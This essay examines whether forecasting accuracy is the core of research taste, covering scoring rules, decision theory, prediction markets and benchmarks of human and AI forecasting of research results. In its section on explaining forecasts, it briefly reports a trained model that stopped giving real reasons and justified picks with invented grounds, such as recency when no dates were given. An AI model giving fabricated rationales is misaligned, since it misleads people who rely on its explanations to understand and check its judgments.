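# Whether forecasting accuracy amounts to research taste

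## What do "research taste" and "forecasting accuracy" mean?

Research taste is the judgment that guides open-ended decisions in research, such as what to study, what to try and what to conclude. Forecasting accuracy is how well the probabilities someone states in advance match what happens. Some researchers hold the prediction view, which is that accurately predicting research results is the core of research taste. Others reply that taste also includes having ideas, framing problems and knowing which answers would be worth having. The disagreement matters in practice because AI developers would like to train their systems in taste, and a computer can score predictions once the results are in.

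A researcher might want to know why a language model answers questions less well when the relevant passage is inside a long document. The researcher has five candidate experiments and one month, which is enough time for only one of them. The first repeats a published test on a newer model. The second moves the relevant passage to the start of the document. The third pads the document with blank filler, to separate the effect of length from that of distracting content. The fourth retrains a small model on longer texts. The fifth redesigns the model and will probably fail.

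A good predictor would give a 95% chance that the repeat confirms the published result, 70% that moving the passage helps, 50% that filler does as much damage as real text, 40% that the retraining works, and perhaps 10% that the redesign does. These estimates are useful, since nobody should spend a month confirming something that is 95% likely unless the other 5% matters a great deal. But they don't determine which experiment to run. A researcher with good taste might choose the filler experiment because its two possible results call for different repairs, or the redesign because a 10% chance of something that valuable is better than a near-certain small gain. The researcher might also reject all five and propose a sixth. After the experiment, someone would still have to decide whether a two-point difference was a finding or noise. A defender of the prediction view can answer that much of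 this is also prediction, but about more distant results.

### Definitions of research taste

*Research Taste*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, where much of this discussion takes place, defines taste as the intuition that guides researchers toward productive lines of inquiry. This is the shortest definition in use, and longer ones differ over what the intuition covers.

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, defines taste very broadly, as whatever guides a researcher through decisions that have no obvious right answer. These decisions include choosing the problem, telling an interesting anomaly from an artifact, designing an experiment that cleanly separates two hypotheses, and finding the one claim in a mess of findings that other people need to hear. His definition includes explicit understanding of the field and the ability to have new ideas,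 as well as gut feeling. Forecasting could hardly be all of taste on a definition this broad.

L Rudolf L, who interviewed researchers about what makes them good at their work, uses "taste" more narrowly, to mean skill at picking hypotheses that are likely to be true and experiments that are likely to be informative. Researchers need this skill because there are far too many possible hypotheses and experiments to try them all. In this account, generating ideas, interpreting results with enough suspicion and communicating them are separate skills. A small edge in picking compounds quickly. If a proof takes four steps, a mathematician who picks the right move 80% of the time gets through in 41% of attempts, while one who picks it 60% of the time gets through in only 13%. The view that taste is prediction is most plausible under this definition, because picking a hypothesis that is likely to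 be true is very nearly a forecast, though picking an informative experiment is less obviously one.

Oliver Sourbut describes taste as a learned feel for the value of information, meaning how much learning a certain result before making a decision should improve that decision. *Research is exploration*, a short forum comment, similarly describes taste as rules of thumb for generating, refining and selecting plans for experiments. This account includes coming up with proposals as part of taste, whereas L Rudolf L treats that as separate. The comment adds that because the rules are based on past experiments, they become less reliable as a field moves into areas those experiments did not cover.

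*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark for AI models, splits research taste into three abilities: picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. It measures only the last two. The model under test receives a fixed problem and describes experiments in words, a separate coding agent carries them out, and the model reads the reports and decides what to do next. The benchmark then compares how much computing the model and a human expert each needed to reach the same score. A model that needs 20 hours of processor time where the expert needed 40 has, by this definition, twice the expert's experimental taste. Forecasts are not part of this measure, so testing whether good forecasters do well on it would not be circular.

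Some people consider choosing good problems, which Jaffe and Sherburn leave out, the main part of research taste. Chris Olah, an AI researcher who blogs as colah, defined taste in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) as roughly the ability to choose good problems. In an interview, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*, he added the choice of good approaches to those problems, and distinguished taste from technique, which covers skills like programming and training models.

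Research taste includes tactical taste and strategic taste. Tactical taste is used to choose and interpret experiments within a given problem, and strategic taste is used to choose which problems to work on. In the example above, picking the filler experiment takes tactical taste, and deciding to spend a month on long documents takes strategic taste.

People learn to make tactical decisions much faster than strategic ones because they get feedback sooner. Nanda estimates that feedback often takes minutes or days for a tactical decision, and months or years for a strategic one. Olah likewise notes that properly testing an idea for a research problem often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few results a year. Olah suggests getting faster feedback, for instance by asking a respected mentor to rate a list of ideas from 1 to 10. L Rudolf L estimates that mentor feedback is about 7,000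 times faster, assuming a mentor can comment on ten ideas in an hour while one large experiment takes a month. But the researcher then learns to predict the mentor, who may be wrong.

### Forecasts and how to score them

A forecast is a probability or number that someone states before knowing the result. It can be scored only if the question gets a definite answer, or "resolves". The question "Will this method work?" does not resolve unless someone chooses a threshold for success, such as raising accuracy on a particular test by at least five percentage points.

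The choice of threshold can determine whether a forecast comes true. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave AI agents recent papers on language processing and had them propose small follow-up experiments, each with a threshold for the result to pass. Four of the agent set-ups proposed testing whether a model's own mistakes harm its output more than random mistakes of equal size. Three set the threshold at 5 percentage points and their results passed, while the fourth set it at 8 and its result fell short. Yet the three AI reviewers read all four results as support for the same hypothesis. If the fourth set-up had confidently forecast a pass, it would have scored badly even though its hypothesis had held up.

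Most forecasts that bear on research taste are conditional forecasts, which state what would result if someone carried out a given experiment or project. The researcher with five candidates and one month can check only one of the five forecasts, and it isn't a random sample because the researcher chose which candidate to pursue. Kanke avoided this problem by having a separate AI agent attempt every proposal, including those the proposing agents had ranked last, and 412 of the 415 experiments finished. This is feasible when each experiment is limited to 45 minutes on a single processor, but it rarely would be for month-long projects.

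Once a question resolves, a scoring rule turns the stated probability and the outcome into a number. Write p for the probability and y for the outcome, with y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if it does not. The two most familiar rules are then:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Logarithmic score = y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.8. The Brier score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not, and lower scores are better. The logarithmic score is ln 0.8, about −0.22, if the event happens and ln 0.2, about −1.61, if it does not, and higher scores are better.

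Both are proper scoring rules. As *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) explains, a rule is proper if the expected score is best when the stated confidence equals the true probability, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe. Someone who believes 0.8 and says 0.8 expects a Brier score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Saying 1 gives a worse expected score of 0.20, and saying 0.5 gives 0.25. Many natural-looking rules are not proper. If the score were the distance between p and y, the same forecaster would expect 0.32 from saying 0.8 and 0.20 from saying 1, and would learn to exaggerate.

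The Brier and logarithmic rules differ in how they penalize confident mistakes. A forecast of 0.99 for something that fails to happen receives a Brier penalty of 0.98, just under the maximum of 1. Its logarithmic penalty is about 4.6, and that penalty grows without limit as the forecast approaches certainty. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained language models on such scores and, partly for this reason, restricted all forecasts to the range from 0.001 to 0.999. This limits the logarithmic penalty to about 6.9.

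A single average score combines two qualities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 80% happen about 80% of the time. Turtel and colleagues measure calibration by sorting forecasts into ten bins and comparing the average forecast in each bin with the share of its events that happened. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that did not. Guessing would score 0.5 on this measure, and perfect discrimination would score 1.

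A forecaster can be well calibrated without discriminating well, or discriminate well without being well calibrated. In the set of news questions that Turtel and colleagues held back for testing, 28.5% resolved to yes. Someone who answered 28.5% to every question would be perfectly calibrated but have no discrimination, and would get a Brier score of about 0.204. Someone who said 60% for every event that happened and 50% for every event that didn't would discriminate perfectly but get a worse Brier score, about 0.224. Training with different scoring rules can also favour different qualities. Of the models that Turtel and colleagues trained, the one rewarded with the Brier score discriminated best (0.751, against 0.741 for the one rewarded with the logarithmic score), while the one rewarded with the logarithmic score was the best calibrated. These differences are small, and the main comparison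 used one training run per rule.

Discrimination helps the researcher with five candidates rank them by promise. Calibration matters for the redesign because a 10% chance of success may justify a month of work when a 1% chance would not.

### Four claims about accuracy and taste

People who tie forecasting to taste may mean any of four things. The prediction view, with its word "core", does not settle which.

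The strongest claim is that forecasting accuracy is the same thing as research taste. If so, two researchers who forecast equally well cannot differ in taste, and a test of forecasting is also a test of taste. One excellent forecaster who never has an idea worth testing would refute this claim, at least under Nanda's definition. Kanke's design allows the claim to fail because the agents did two separate tasks. They first estimated each experiment's probability of passing its threshold, then ranked the five experiments by how much they were worth pursuing.

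A somewhat weaker claim is that accuracy is enough for taste. On this view, taste may involve other things, but anyone who can predict results well enough will choose well. A laboratory relies on this claim when it ranks candidate experiments by a model's predictions and runs the top-ranked ones. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) comes close to making the claim. It reports on language models trained to compare research ideas by their likely success, and proposes using such predictors to reward AI agents that do research. It acknowledges that there is too little evidence so far on how well the predictors would work for shortlisting ideas.

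Many researchers claim only that accuracy is one component of taste. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) argues that many promising ideas fail when tried, so putting the better ones first requires predicting results without running the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn call prediction an instrumental capability, because a researcher who already knows how an experiment will turn out can save the compute for one whose outcome is uncertain. Kanke adds the condition that the outcome of a useful experiment should not be obvious in advance. If accuracy is a component of taste, better forecasts should lead to better choices, all else being equal, but the claim leaves open how much better.

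Forecasting accuracy may instead be only a sign of research taste. Years of watching experiments succeed and fail could improve both a researcher's forecasts and their research choices, without either causing the other. Accuracy would then be good enough for deciding whom to hire, but less reliable as a training target, because a system rewarded for accurate forecasts may learn to make them without developing taste.

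*TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) aims to measure research taste in language models. It tests whether models can tell, before anyone carries out an approach, that it will yield insights or improvements, and it uses how fast papers gather citations as the measure. Predicting citations therefore stands in for predicting results, and predicting results stands in for taste, and each of these substitutions needs its own justification.

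### Why the question matters now

AI agents can already write the code for an experiment, run it and report on it, but choosing which experiments to run seems harder for them. Kanke cites a 2026 assessment by the evaluation group METR, which found no evidence that any of four leading AI laboratories relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. The usual way to improve a model at such a task is reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well and so needs many scores. Human graders produce scores slowly and often disagree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers to judge research proposals, and judging the proposals written for five prompts took 90 minutes. One researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of others 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% only after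 the researchers had discussed the proposals in pairs, and only for judgments they held with strong confidence.

A prediction can be scored without a grader once its outcome is known. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on forecasts of real-world events, using proper scoring rules as the reward, and improved its Brier score by 27%. These rewards are delayed and sparse, according to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026). In research they also take resources to obtain, because somebody has to run the experiment, and agents already propose experiments faster than they can carry them out, according to *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026).

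One model's forecasts can therefore also help train another model to propose experiments, by standing in for the results. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*. They calculated that running all 25,600 proposals to score them, at about 45 processor-hours each, would have taken about 1.15 million processor-hours and cost more than $16 million. Instead, they used predicted gains as the reward and periodically ran the proposals that the predictor rated highest, so that it could take the true results into account. Without these runs, the predictor ended up ranking proposals worse than chance.

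## Why might predicting results be the core of research judgment?

Using forecasts in place of experimental results makes sense only if good research choices depend mostly on good predictions. The strongest argument that they do comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose when consequences are uncertain.

### From choices to forecasts

Expected utility theory is the orthodox account of rational choice, according to *Decision Theory*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. To apply it, a researcher lists the possible outcomes of each available action, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, and adds the products:

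expected value of an action = sum over outcomes of P(outcome | action) × value(outcome)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(outcome | action) is a conditional forecast. The researcher then takes the action with the highest expected value.

Suppose two researchers are choosing between the retraining and the redesign from the long-document example. They agree that a successful retraining would be worth 20 units of something they both care about, such as weeks of work saved for other people. A successful redesign would be worth 100, and a failure of either would be worth nothing. Both give the retraining a 40% chance of success, so its expected value is 8. One gives the redesign a 10% chance, for an expected value of 10, and chooses it. The other gives it 5%, for an expected value of 5, and chooses the retraining. They have the same options and values, and both choose the higher expected value,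 so only their forecasts can explain why they choose differently. If 5% is right, the first researcher gives up 3 units in expectation by choosing the redesign, and a colleague might well call that poor taste.

If two researchers have the same options and values and both follow the expected utility formula, they can disagree only about what will happen. This reduction is central to the prediction view. Expected utility theorists count a dislike of risk as part of the values, so they don't treat it as a separate source of disagreement.

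An experiment can be the better choice even when its result is harder to predict, because the value of an outcome includes whatever the researcher can do after learning it. The filler experiment might be worth 9 units either way, because each result points to a different repair. It would then beat the retraining even though its two results are equally likely.

The reduction has a gap, however, because we cannot tell from choices alone whether people differ in their forecasts or in their values. A third researcher might agree that the redesign has only a 5% chance of success but value success at 200 units. The redesign would then also be worth 10 units in expectation, so this researcher would pick it too.

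A defender can reply that many differences in value are really differences in forecasts about the longer run. Researchers usually want a result partly for what it will lead to, so the same formula applies one step further on:

value of an outcome = sum over consequences of P(consequence | outcome) × value(consequence)

Perhaps all three researchers think that widespread adoption of a redesigned model would be worth 500 units, but the first two give a successful redesign a 20% chance of adoption and the third gives it 40%. Multiplying 500 by these probabilities gives the values of 100 and 200, so their apparent disagreement about value would be a disagreement about how other people will react.

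Repeating the step pushes values back toward ends that most researchers share, such as curing a disease. It never eliminates values, since somebody still has to decide that adoption is worth 500. However well they both predict, two researchers may still choose differently if one wants to explain why models lose track of long documents and the other only wants to sell a model that doesn't.

Decision theory also doesn't show that the forecasts have to be good. The *Decision Theory* entry calls its subject "a minimal account of rationality", which covers whether a person's beliefs and desires fit together, but not which desires are appropriate or which beliefs are reasonable. Someone with absurd forecasts could follow the formula perfectly. Defenders of the prediction view therefore have to add the claim that researchers differ mainly in how accurate their forecasts are. Three further arguments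 support that claim.

### Large search spaces

L Rudolf L's argument starts from how a small edge compounds in a large search. The two mathematicians with the four-step proof, who pick the right move 80% and 60% of the time, succeed in 41% and 13% of attempts. If every attempt starts afresh, the first needs about 2.4 attempts on average and the second about 7.7. The gap widens with longer proofs. Over ten steps, they would succeed in about 11% and 0.6% of attempts, so the first would succeed nearly 18 times as often.

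A second version of the argument is about hypotheses. One bit of information halves a set of equally likely hypotheses, so someone who is 15 bits short of the answer has 32,768 left to search, while someone who knows five bits more has 1,024, which is 32 times fewer.

L Rudolf L's account doesn't spell out how closely this version ties taste to forecasting. Suppose both researchers consider all their remaining possibilities equally likely, and the truth is among them. One then gives the true hypothesis a probability of 1 in 1,024, and the other gives it 1 in 32,768. Their forecasting scores, using base-2 logarithms, are −10 and −15, and the difference between them equals the five-bit head start.

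The value of the head start depends on how the two forecasters search. If they can only test hypotheses one at a time, the better forecaster will need about 500 tests on average and the other about 16,000. If they can design experiments that each rule out half of the remaining hypotheses, they will need 10 and 15 respectively. Good experimental design therefore shrinks the better forecaster's advantage from a factor of 32 to a factor of 1.5, and designing such experiments is also part of taste. L Rudolf L also concedes that researchers are rarely looking for a single hypothesis in a well-defined set.

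L Rudolf L's own evidence is an anecdote about getting stuck on some mathematics while working on a master's thesis. A doctoral student supervising the work got further in an hour than L Rudolf L had in several, and a professor then needed only fifteen minutes to try something that worked. L Rudolf L attributes some of this to speed with derivations, but most of it to a gut feeling for the most promising next step. The story fits the prediction view, but it fits equally well with the professor having thought of a step that had not occurred to the others. In that case, the professor's advantage may have come from having another option to try, rather than from forecasting how it would turn out.

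### Learning by predicting

People who teach research taste often tell their students to practise predicting. Nanda compares a new researcher's intuition to an untrained neural network that needs a lot of data. He recommends writing down explicit predictions, checking them and asking what went wrong. Before asking a mentor whether to run experiment A or B, the student should predict the answer and the reasons for it. Students can also practise on papers by guessing the methods and results before reading them.

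Olah, writing as colah, suggests that researchers compare what they expected from their own ideas with the results other people get when they try the same ideas. Someone who brainstorms seriously has tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they try, so other people's projects provide feedback that would otherwise take years to collect.

If researchers improve their taste by comparing expectations with results, they are plausibly building a model that predicts results. *Research is exploration* comes close to this when it describes the rules behind taste as partly general models learned from experience of experiments, including second-hand experience from textbooks and interviews with experts. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* notes that forecasting skill also comes from experience, and that even experts acquire it only through a substantial amount. The argument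 is especially attractive to people training AI models, because a model can practise on tens of thousands of experiments, while a person might see a few hundred.

An older dispute in cognitive science, recounted in *how to learn taste* (2026), bears on what such practice would improve. The Nobel laureate Herbert Simon held that people learn to find good problems the same way they learn to play chess or solve logic puzzles. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, who studied art students, held that finding problems is distinct from solving them. Practice with feedback should improve strategic taste as well as tactical taste if Simon was right, but if Csikszentmihalyi was, a researcher could become very good at predicting experiments within a given problem and still choose dull problems.

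The argument from learning is weaker than the one from decision theory, because an exercise can build a skill without being the skill. Pianists practise scales, for example, but playing scales well is not the core of musicianship. Nanda also tells students to study a mentor's questions and principles, and a student might learn more from that than from guessing the mentor's verdict.

Learning to predict a mentor can even teach the wrong thing. In a reply that Olah collected, the AI researcher Christian Szegedy traced most of his research errors to heeding criticism from mentors he respected, and recalled that people had at first dismissed most of his best work as useless or uninteresting. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, since people whose dismissed ideas really were useless are less likely to tell such stories.

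### Experiments that nobody needs to run

Jaffe and Sherburn expect researchers who predict well to save time by skipping experiments whose results they already know. Suppose a researcher would otherwise run ten four-hour experiments, but can predict three of them well enough to leave them out. The remaining seven take 28 hours instead of 40, which gives a compute multiplier of about 1.4. Skipping half would double the researcher's speed.

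Skipping experiments to save time helps only if they would have turned out as predicted. A researcher who wrongly rules out the one experiment that would have worked saves four hours, but the project may fail as a result.

Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) put a version of the idea into practice in *AI Research Preference Models*. They started with an AI agent that could propose many more solutions to machine learning problems than it could run. They added a language model that reads the candidates' plans and code, along with the solutions already tried, and predicts which candidate is most promising. This raised the agent's average score on a benchmark of machine learning research tasks from 0.684 to 0.711. A second version, which could also run small pilot experiments before deciding, reached 0.729. With either version, the agent needed only about 15 hours to match what it had achieved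 in 24 hours without guidance.

These results are good evidence that prediction helps an agent choose among its own proposals. However, the gains in final score are modest, and the better version achieved its gains by running some small experiments as well as predicting the results of large ones. The setting also suits the prediction view unusually well, because the benchmark gives every solution a definite score and a higher score is by definition better. Nobody has to ask whether the problem was worth solving.

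### Restating judgments as forecasts

Researchers often call a line of work deep, or a problem ripe, without predicting the result of any particular experiment. The most general way to defend forecasting as the core of taste is to restate such judgments as predictions of what people will think later. For example, "this is a promising direction" becomes "there is a 70% chance that experts will consider this work worthwhile in five years". If every judgment of promise can be restated this way, forecasting covers strategic taste as well as tactical taste.

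The economist Robin Hanson has worked out the most detailed schemes of this sort. Hanson (1990), in *Could Gambling Save Science*, proposed that scientists bet on the answers to scientific questions, so that funders could choose the questions without having to choose the people or the methods. The scheme suits questions likely to get an agreed answer, such as whether most dark matter consists of particles called axions. But much of strategic taste lies in choosing the question, which the scheme leaves to the funder.

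Hanson's proposal in *How To Fund Prestige Science* makes that choice part of what is forecast. Every paper would have a small chance of being picked at random for evaluation in, say, 30 years. Several independent groups of historians would then rank it against other papers of its time, based on how important its topic was, how true and original its claims were, how much influence it had, and how much it could have had with more attention. In the meantime, people could trade assets that pay out according to the rank, and the market price would serve as a forecast of it. Hanson proposes similar markets for people, projects and institutions.

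These forecasts can be conditional, as the expected-value formula requires. Traders could estimate how highly a paper would rank if a particular journal published it, or how highly a scientist would rank if a particular university hired them. Similarly, a laboratory head could ask how highly each of five projects would rank if funded, and pick the one with the highest forecast.

Hanson gives reasons for such a long wait in a later version, *Intellectual Prestige Futures*. Historians in the distant future would know less about our world but much more about which lines of thought had proved fruitful. They could also afford to be thorough, because one dollar grows to a million in 204 years at 7% a year, the average return on American shares after inflation. Hanson suggests letting the payout rise more than proportionally with rank, so that a scientist who will probably achieve little but might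 do something great could be worth more than a reliably good one. The same reasoning can justify a redesign with a 10% chance of success.

AI researchers have used outcomes that arrive sooner, such as publication and citations. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) defines taste as the capacity to judge which untested ideas are worth pursuing. It reports that models trained on publication outcomes did better than their untrained versions in all 24 combinations of model and field. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a forum post about TastyBench, describes a test that scored each model by how closely its ranking of 38 papers matched their ranking by citations.

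The restatement still depends on someone else's judgment, though it is ingenious and may be enough for many practical purposes. A model that predicts journal decisions learns what editors and reviewers like, and one that predicts citations learns what gets cited. Even Hanson's historians have to decide how important a topic was, which is not a forecast. Hanson would keep them honest by having later historians judge them in turn, with markets to predict those verdicts as well. But no matter how many rounds of historians are added, each one has to judge what mattered, and the forecasters are only trying to match those judgments.

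The move also makes the prediction view harder to refute, but somewhat less informative. If any good judgment counts as a forecast of what an ideal judge would eventually think, taste is prediction by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. The view matters in practice only when the verdict comes soon enough to score the forecaster. Five years is already a long time to wait when training a model, and 30 years is most of a scientist's career.

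### How much defenders claim

The idea that taste is a kind of foresight is much older than language models. In a passage reproduced by the website The Marginalian (2012), the Cambridge pathologist W. I. B. Beveridge wrote in *The Art of Scientific Investigation* (1957) that a person with a flair for choosing profitable lines of research can see further than others where the work is leading. Beveridge comes closer than most to equating taste with prediction, since he offers foresight as another way of explaining what taste is. But his scientist foresees, perhaps only as vague hints, that the work leads toward some crucial question. Such a forecast would be hard to score because the scientist may have no particular hypothesis in mind.

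Most recent writers on AI stop short of calling prediction the core of research judgment. Even L Rudolf L's definition covers more than prediction. Jaffe and Sherburn call prediction instrumental and list it as one of three ways extra thinking could make an automated researcher more efficient, along with analysing finished experiments and coming up with hypotheses. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* calls predicting an idea's chance of success "crucial" for speeding up research, which makes it a necessary component. *Forecasting Research Success Through Learned Comparison of Scientific Ideas* presents predicting which of two ideas will perform better as a step toward filtering ideas that a language model has already generated.

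Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* that great scientists have strong judgement and foresight, and tie both closely to taste. But they define taste as the capacity to judge and propose research ideas, and proposing ideas is different from forecasting results.

Commenters in online discussions sometimes go further and say that taste is mostly the ability to predict which problems are worth studying, which of them one can solve, and which solutions will matter. But none of these people claims that accuracy and taste are the same thing.

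*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) explicitly treats forecasting as adjacent to taste but distinct from it, because a forecaster predicts what will come of research, while a researcher has to choose the next direction for a particular project. Someone who thinks taste reduces to forecasting would answer that the choice follows from the forecasts, given the other terms in the formula.

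### What the argument takes for granted

"Everything else" includes a good deal, starting with the list of options the formula applies to. Somebody has to think of the filler experiment before anyone can forecast its result. Decision theorists call it "unawareness" when people don't know all the options or outcomes. A forecaster with a fixed list can only select from it. People who object that judging ideas well is different from having good ones are attacking the assumption that the list is already given. A defender can reply that a good enough predictor could pick the one excellent proposal out of ten thousand mediocre ones, but this works only if the excellent one is on the list.

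The formula also needs values. If a funder or a benchmark has already defined success, the researcher can use that definition, but someone choosing a problem usually has to decide what would be worth knowing. Critics who doubt that forecasts can show which problems are worth posing are questioning whether those values can be assumed in advance.

The argument also assumes that the researcher can define the possible outcomes in advance and recognise them afterwards. Suppose the model in the filler experiment answers better with the padding than without it. If the researcher had allowed only for "as much damage as real text" and "less damage", that result would count as "less damage", and the score would not show that anything strange had happened. A researcher with taste would drop the original question and investigate the anomaly. This assumption is the target of the objection that a scoring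 rule can reward only judgments that resolve.

Finally, the researcher needs an accurate forecast for every option, including those that nobody tries. Forecasts for untried options are hard to score. If both researchers in the example had chosen the retraining, they would never have found out what the redesign could do. Even running the redesign once would not have settled whether its chance of success was 5% or 10%, since it would probably have failed either way. Critics also have reason to doubt that people with better average scores choose better experiments, because an average can hide the one error that matters. If success at the repeat is worth only one unit, putting its chance at 85% when it is really 95% doesn't affect the choice, but putting the redesign's chance at 10% when it is really 5% commits the whole month to the wrong experiment.

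## How well can people and AI models predict research results?

The expected-value formula helps researchers only if they can get forecasts that are better than guesses. Several groups have measured the accuracy of these forecasts, first from people and then from language models. Accuracy ranges from no better than a coin flip to about 80%, and much of the difference comes from how the question is posed.

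### Replication markets and BrainBench

Psychologists and economists began by letting researchers bet on replications, in which a second team repeats a published experiment to see whether the effect appears again. In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (2015), Dreber and colleagues had psychologists trade contracts that paid out if a given replication succeeded. A final price above half the payout counted as a forecast of success, and by that measure the markets predicted 71% of the 41 outcomes correctly. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues pooled four such projects in *Predicting replicability* (2021) and found 73% accuracy across 103 findings, about half of which had replicated. Asking the researchers for probabilities worked almost as well as the betting.

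So experts can predict, to some extent, which published findings will replicate. But the traders could read the original paper, including its sample size and statistics, and findings with weaker statistical support were less likely to replicate. Their task was closer to judging whether a finished result is noise than to forecasting an experiment nobody has tried.

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2025) was an early comparison of experts with language models. Luo and colleagues built a test called BrainBench from the abstracts of recent neuroscience papers, pairing each abstract with a copy in which they changed only the results. Forecasters had to pick the real version. Language models, which picked the version they assigned a higher probability as text, were right 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for 171 neuroscientists. However,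 the background in the abstracts may have hinted at the answers, because scientists write it after they know the results. For example, a background that focuses on one brain region suggests that the region turned out to matter.

### Choosing between two research ideas

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues considered BrainBench easy because even a small model fine-tuned (trained further) on examples of the task scored above 80%. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, they asked forecasters to predict which of two methods would win on more of a given set of benchmarks. Forecasters read the research goal, such as getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training, and a summary of each method, but see no results, real or altered.

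An AI model extracted the methods and scores from conference papers, and 16 students corrected the test examples against those papers. The published study has 1,585 test pairs, but the team later gave other researchers a set of 1,750. Every test pair includes at least one idea that appeared after June 1, 2024, the training data cutoff of the main model, GPT-4.1.

Without extra training, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%, even with a tool that found and summarised related papers. After training on 6,000 pairs from earlier papers, it scored 77%. The researchers showed each pair to a model twice, once in each order, and gave credit only if it picked the winner both times. Someone who guessed at random each time would score 25% under this rule, while someone who guessed once and kept that answer would score 50%. Whether the untrained models were no better than random guessing, as the researchers say, therefore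 depends on which kind of guesser they are compared with. Whenever GPT-4.1 picked different winners in the two orders, it was right on one of the two showings, so before training it must have been right on between 52% and 76% of single showings, depending on how often this happened.

For comparison, the team recruited 25 researchers in natural-language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. Five researchers judged the pairs on each of five topics, taking about nine minutes per pair, and 68% of them had published on their topic. The majority vote of each group was right on 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), while the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the best expert on each topic, picked with hindsight, would have raised the experts' total to only 27.

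The system did better than the experts on these 45 pairs, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Only the system was penalised for inconsistency, because the experts saw each pair just once, and this put it at a disadvantage. But the two scores differ by only seven pairs, and with so small a sample, the true accuracy could plausibly be from 35% to 63% for the expert majority and from 50% to 77% for the system. The 45 pairs also seem harder than most, since the system scored 77% on the full set. The experts never attempted the full set, so the common comparison of the system's 77% with their 48.9% is a mistake.

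A system might also score well by picking up on features unrelated to whether an idea works. For instance, authors usually report that their new method beats the older ones, so a system might do well just by picking the newer idea. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy was about the same whether the newer or the older idea had won. Accuracy also held up when they added the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, though the system they tested slightly favoured longer descriptions.

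They then had a language model propose 500 more cues, such as heavier mathematics or a more specialised method, and kept the 289 that pointed to the winner in 25% to 75% of pairs. The system averaged 81.3% accuracy when a cue pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it didn't, so it seems to rely on such cues to some extent but gets most pairs right without them. The human experts did worse here, often preferring a mathematically complex idea that turned out not to work.

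The last test used ideas that had never appeared online, so the model could not have had access to the results. NLP researchers had written about half of the 35 ideas and an AI agent the rest, and other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each one. Pairing each idea with its baseline and dropping ties left 33 pairs, of which the system got 21 right (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

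*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, by Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, repeats the exercise with much smaller models. They built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, which list the scores of competing methods on a benchmark, and set aside 869 for testing. Before training, their two models, each with about 8 billion parameters, scored between 20% and 30%. That is about chance, because under the same two-order rule guessing would score 25% rather than 50%, and always naming the first idea listed would score zero.

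Training raised the accuracy of one of the models, Qwen3-8B, to 77.1%. GPT-5, a much larger model that received no training on the task, scored 61.1%. The other small model, Llama 3.1, reached only 56.5%. Qwen3-8B was right on 71% of the pairs with the closest scores and about 85% of those with a wider gap.

The small model's advantage over GPT-5 is due in large part to its familiarity with similar methods. Mule and colleagues kept test ideas out of the training set but didn't split the data by date, so the model had trained on other methods from the same leaderboards and years. On 705 recent pairs from outside NLP, covering subjects such as speech synthesis and molecular properties, it lost its lead, scoring 45.7% to GPT-5's 46.0%. Some of what the small models learned did carry over to new ideas. The best version scored 67.5% on the 1,750 pairs from Wen's team, which share no ideas with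 the training data.

Both teams also trained models to explain their forecasts. Wen's team trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering, and it scored only 48%. Mule's team did better with reinforcement learning. One version of Qwen3-8B gave coherent reasons and scored 71%, about six points below the version that only named a winner. Another version was just as accurate but gradually stopped giving real reasons. For example, it would write that an idea was better because it was more recent, even though the descriptions contained no dates.

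### Knowing which results are predictable

Experts look better in a study of the natural sciences. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology reported after March 2025. A forecaster reads how the researchers set up the experiment and what they measured, then predicts the result. About 40% of the questions are multiple-choice, 32% ask for a written answer and 28% ask for a number, which must fall within a range that experts consider acceptable.

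The human forecasters, three quarters of whom had doctorates, answered questions in their own subfields and got about 20% right. The 15 language models scored between 14% and 26%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored highest among them on Scale AI's leaderboard, at 25.3%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

A score of 20% is better than it sounds, because only the multiple-choice questions offer much chance of a lucky guess. Those have three or four options each, so someone who guessed on them and got everything else wrong would score roughly 10% to 13% overall. The experts did a little better than that overall, but scored only 9% in chemistry.

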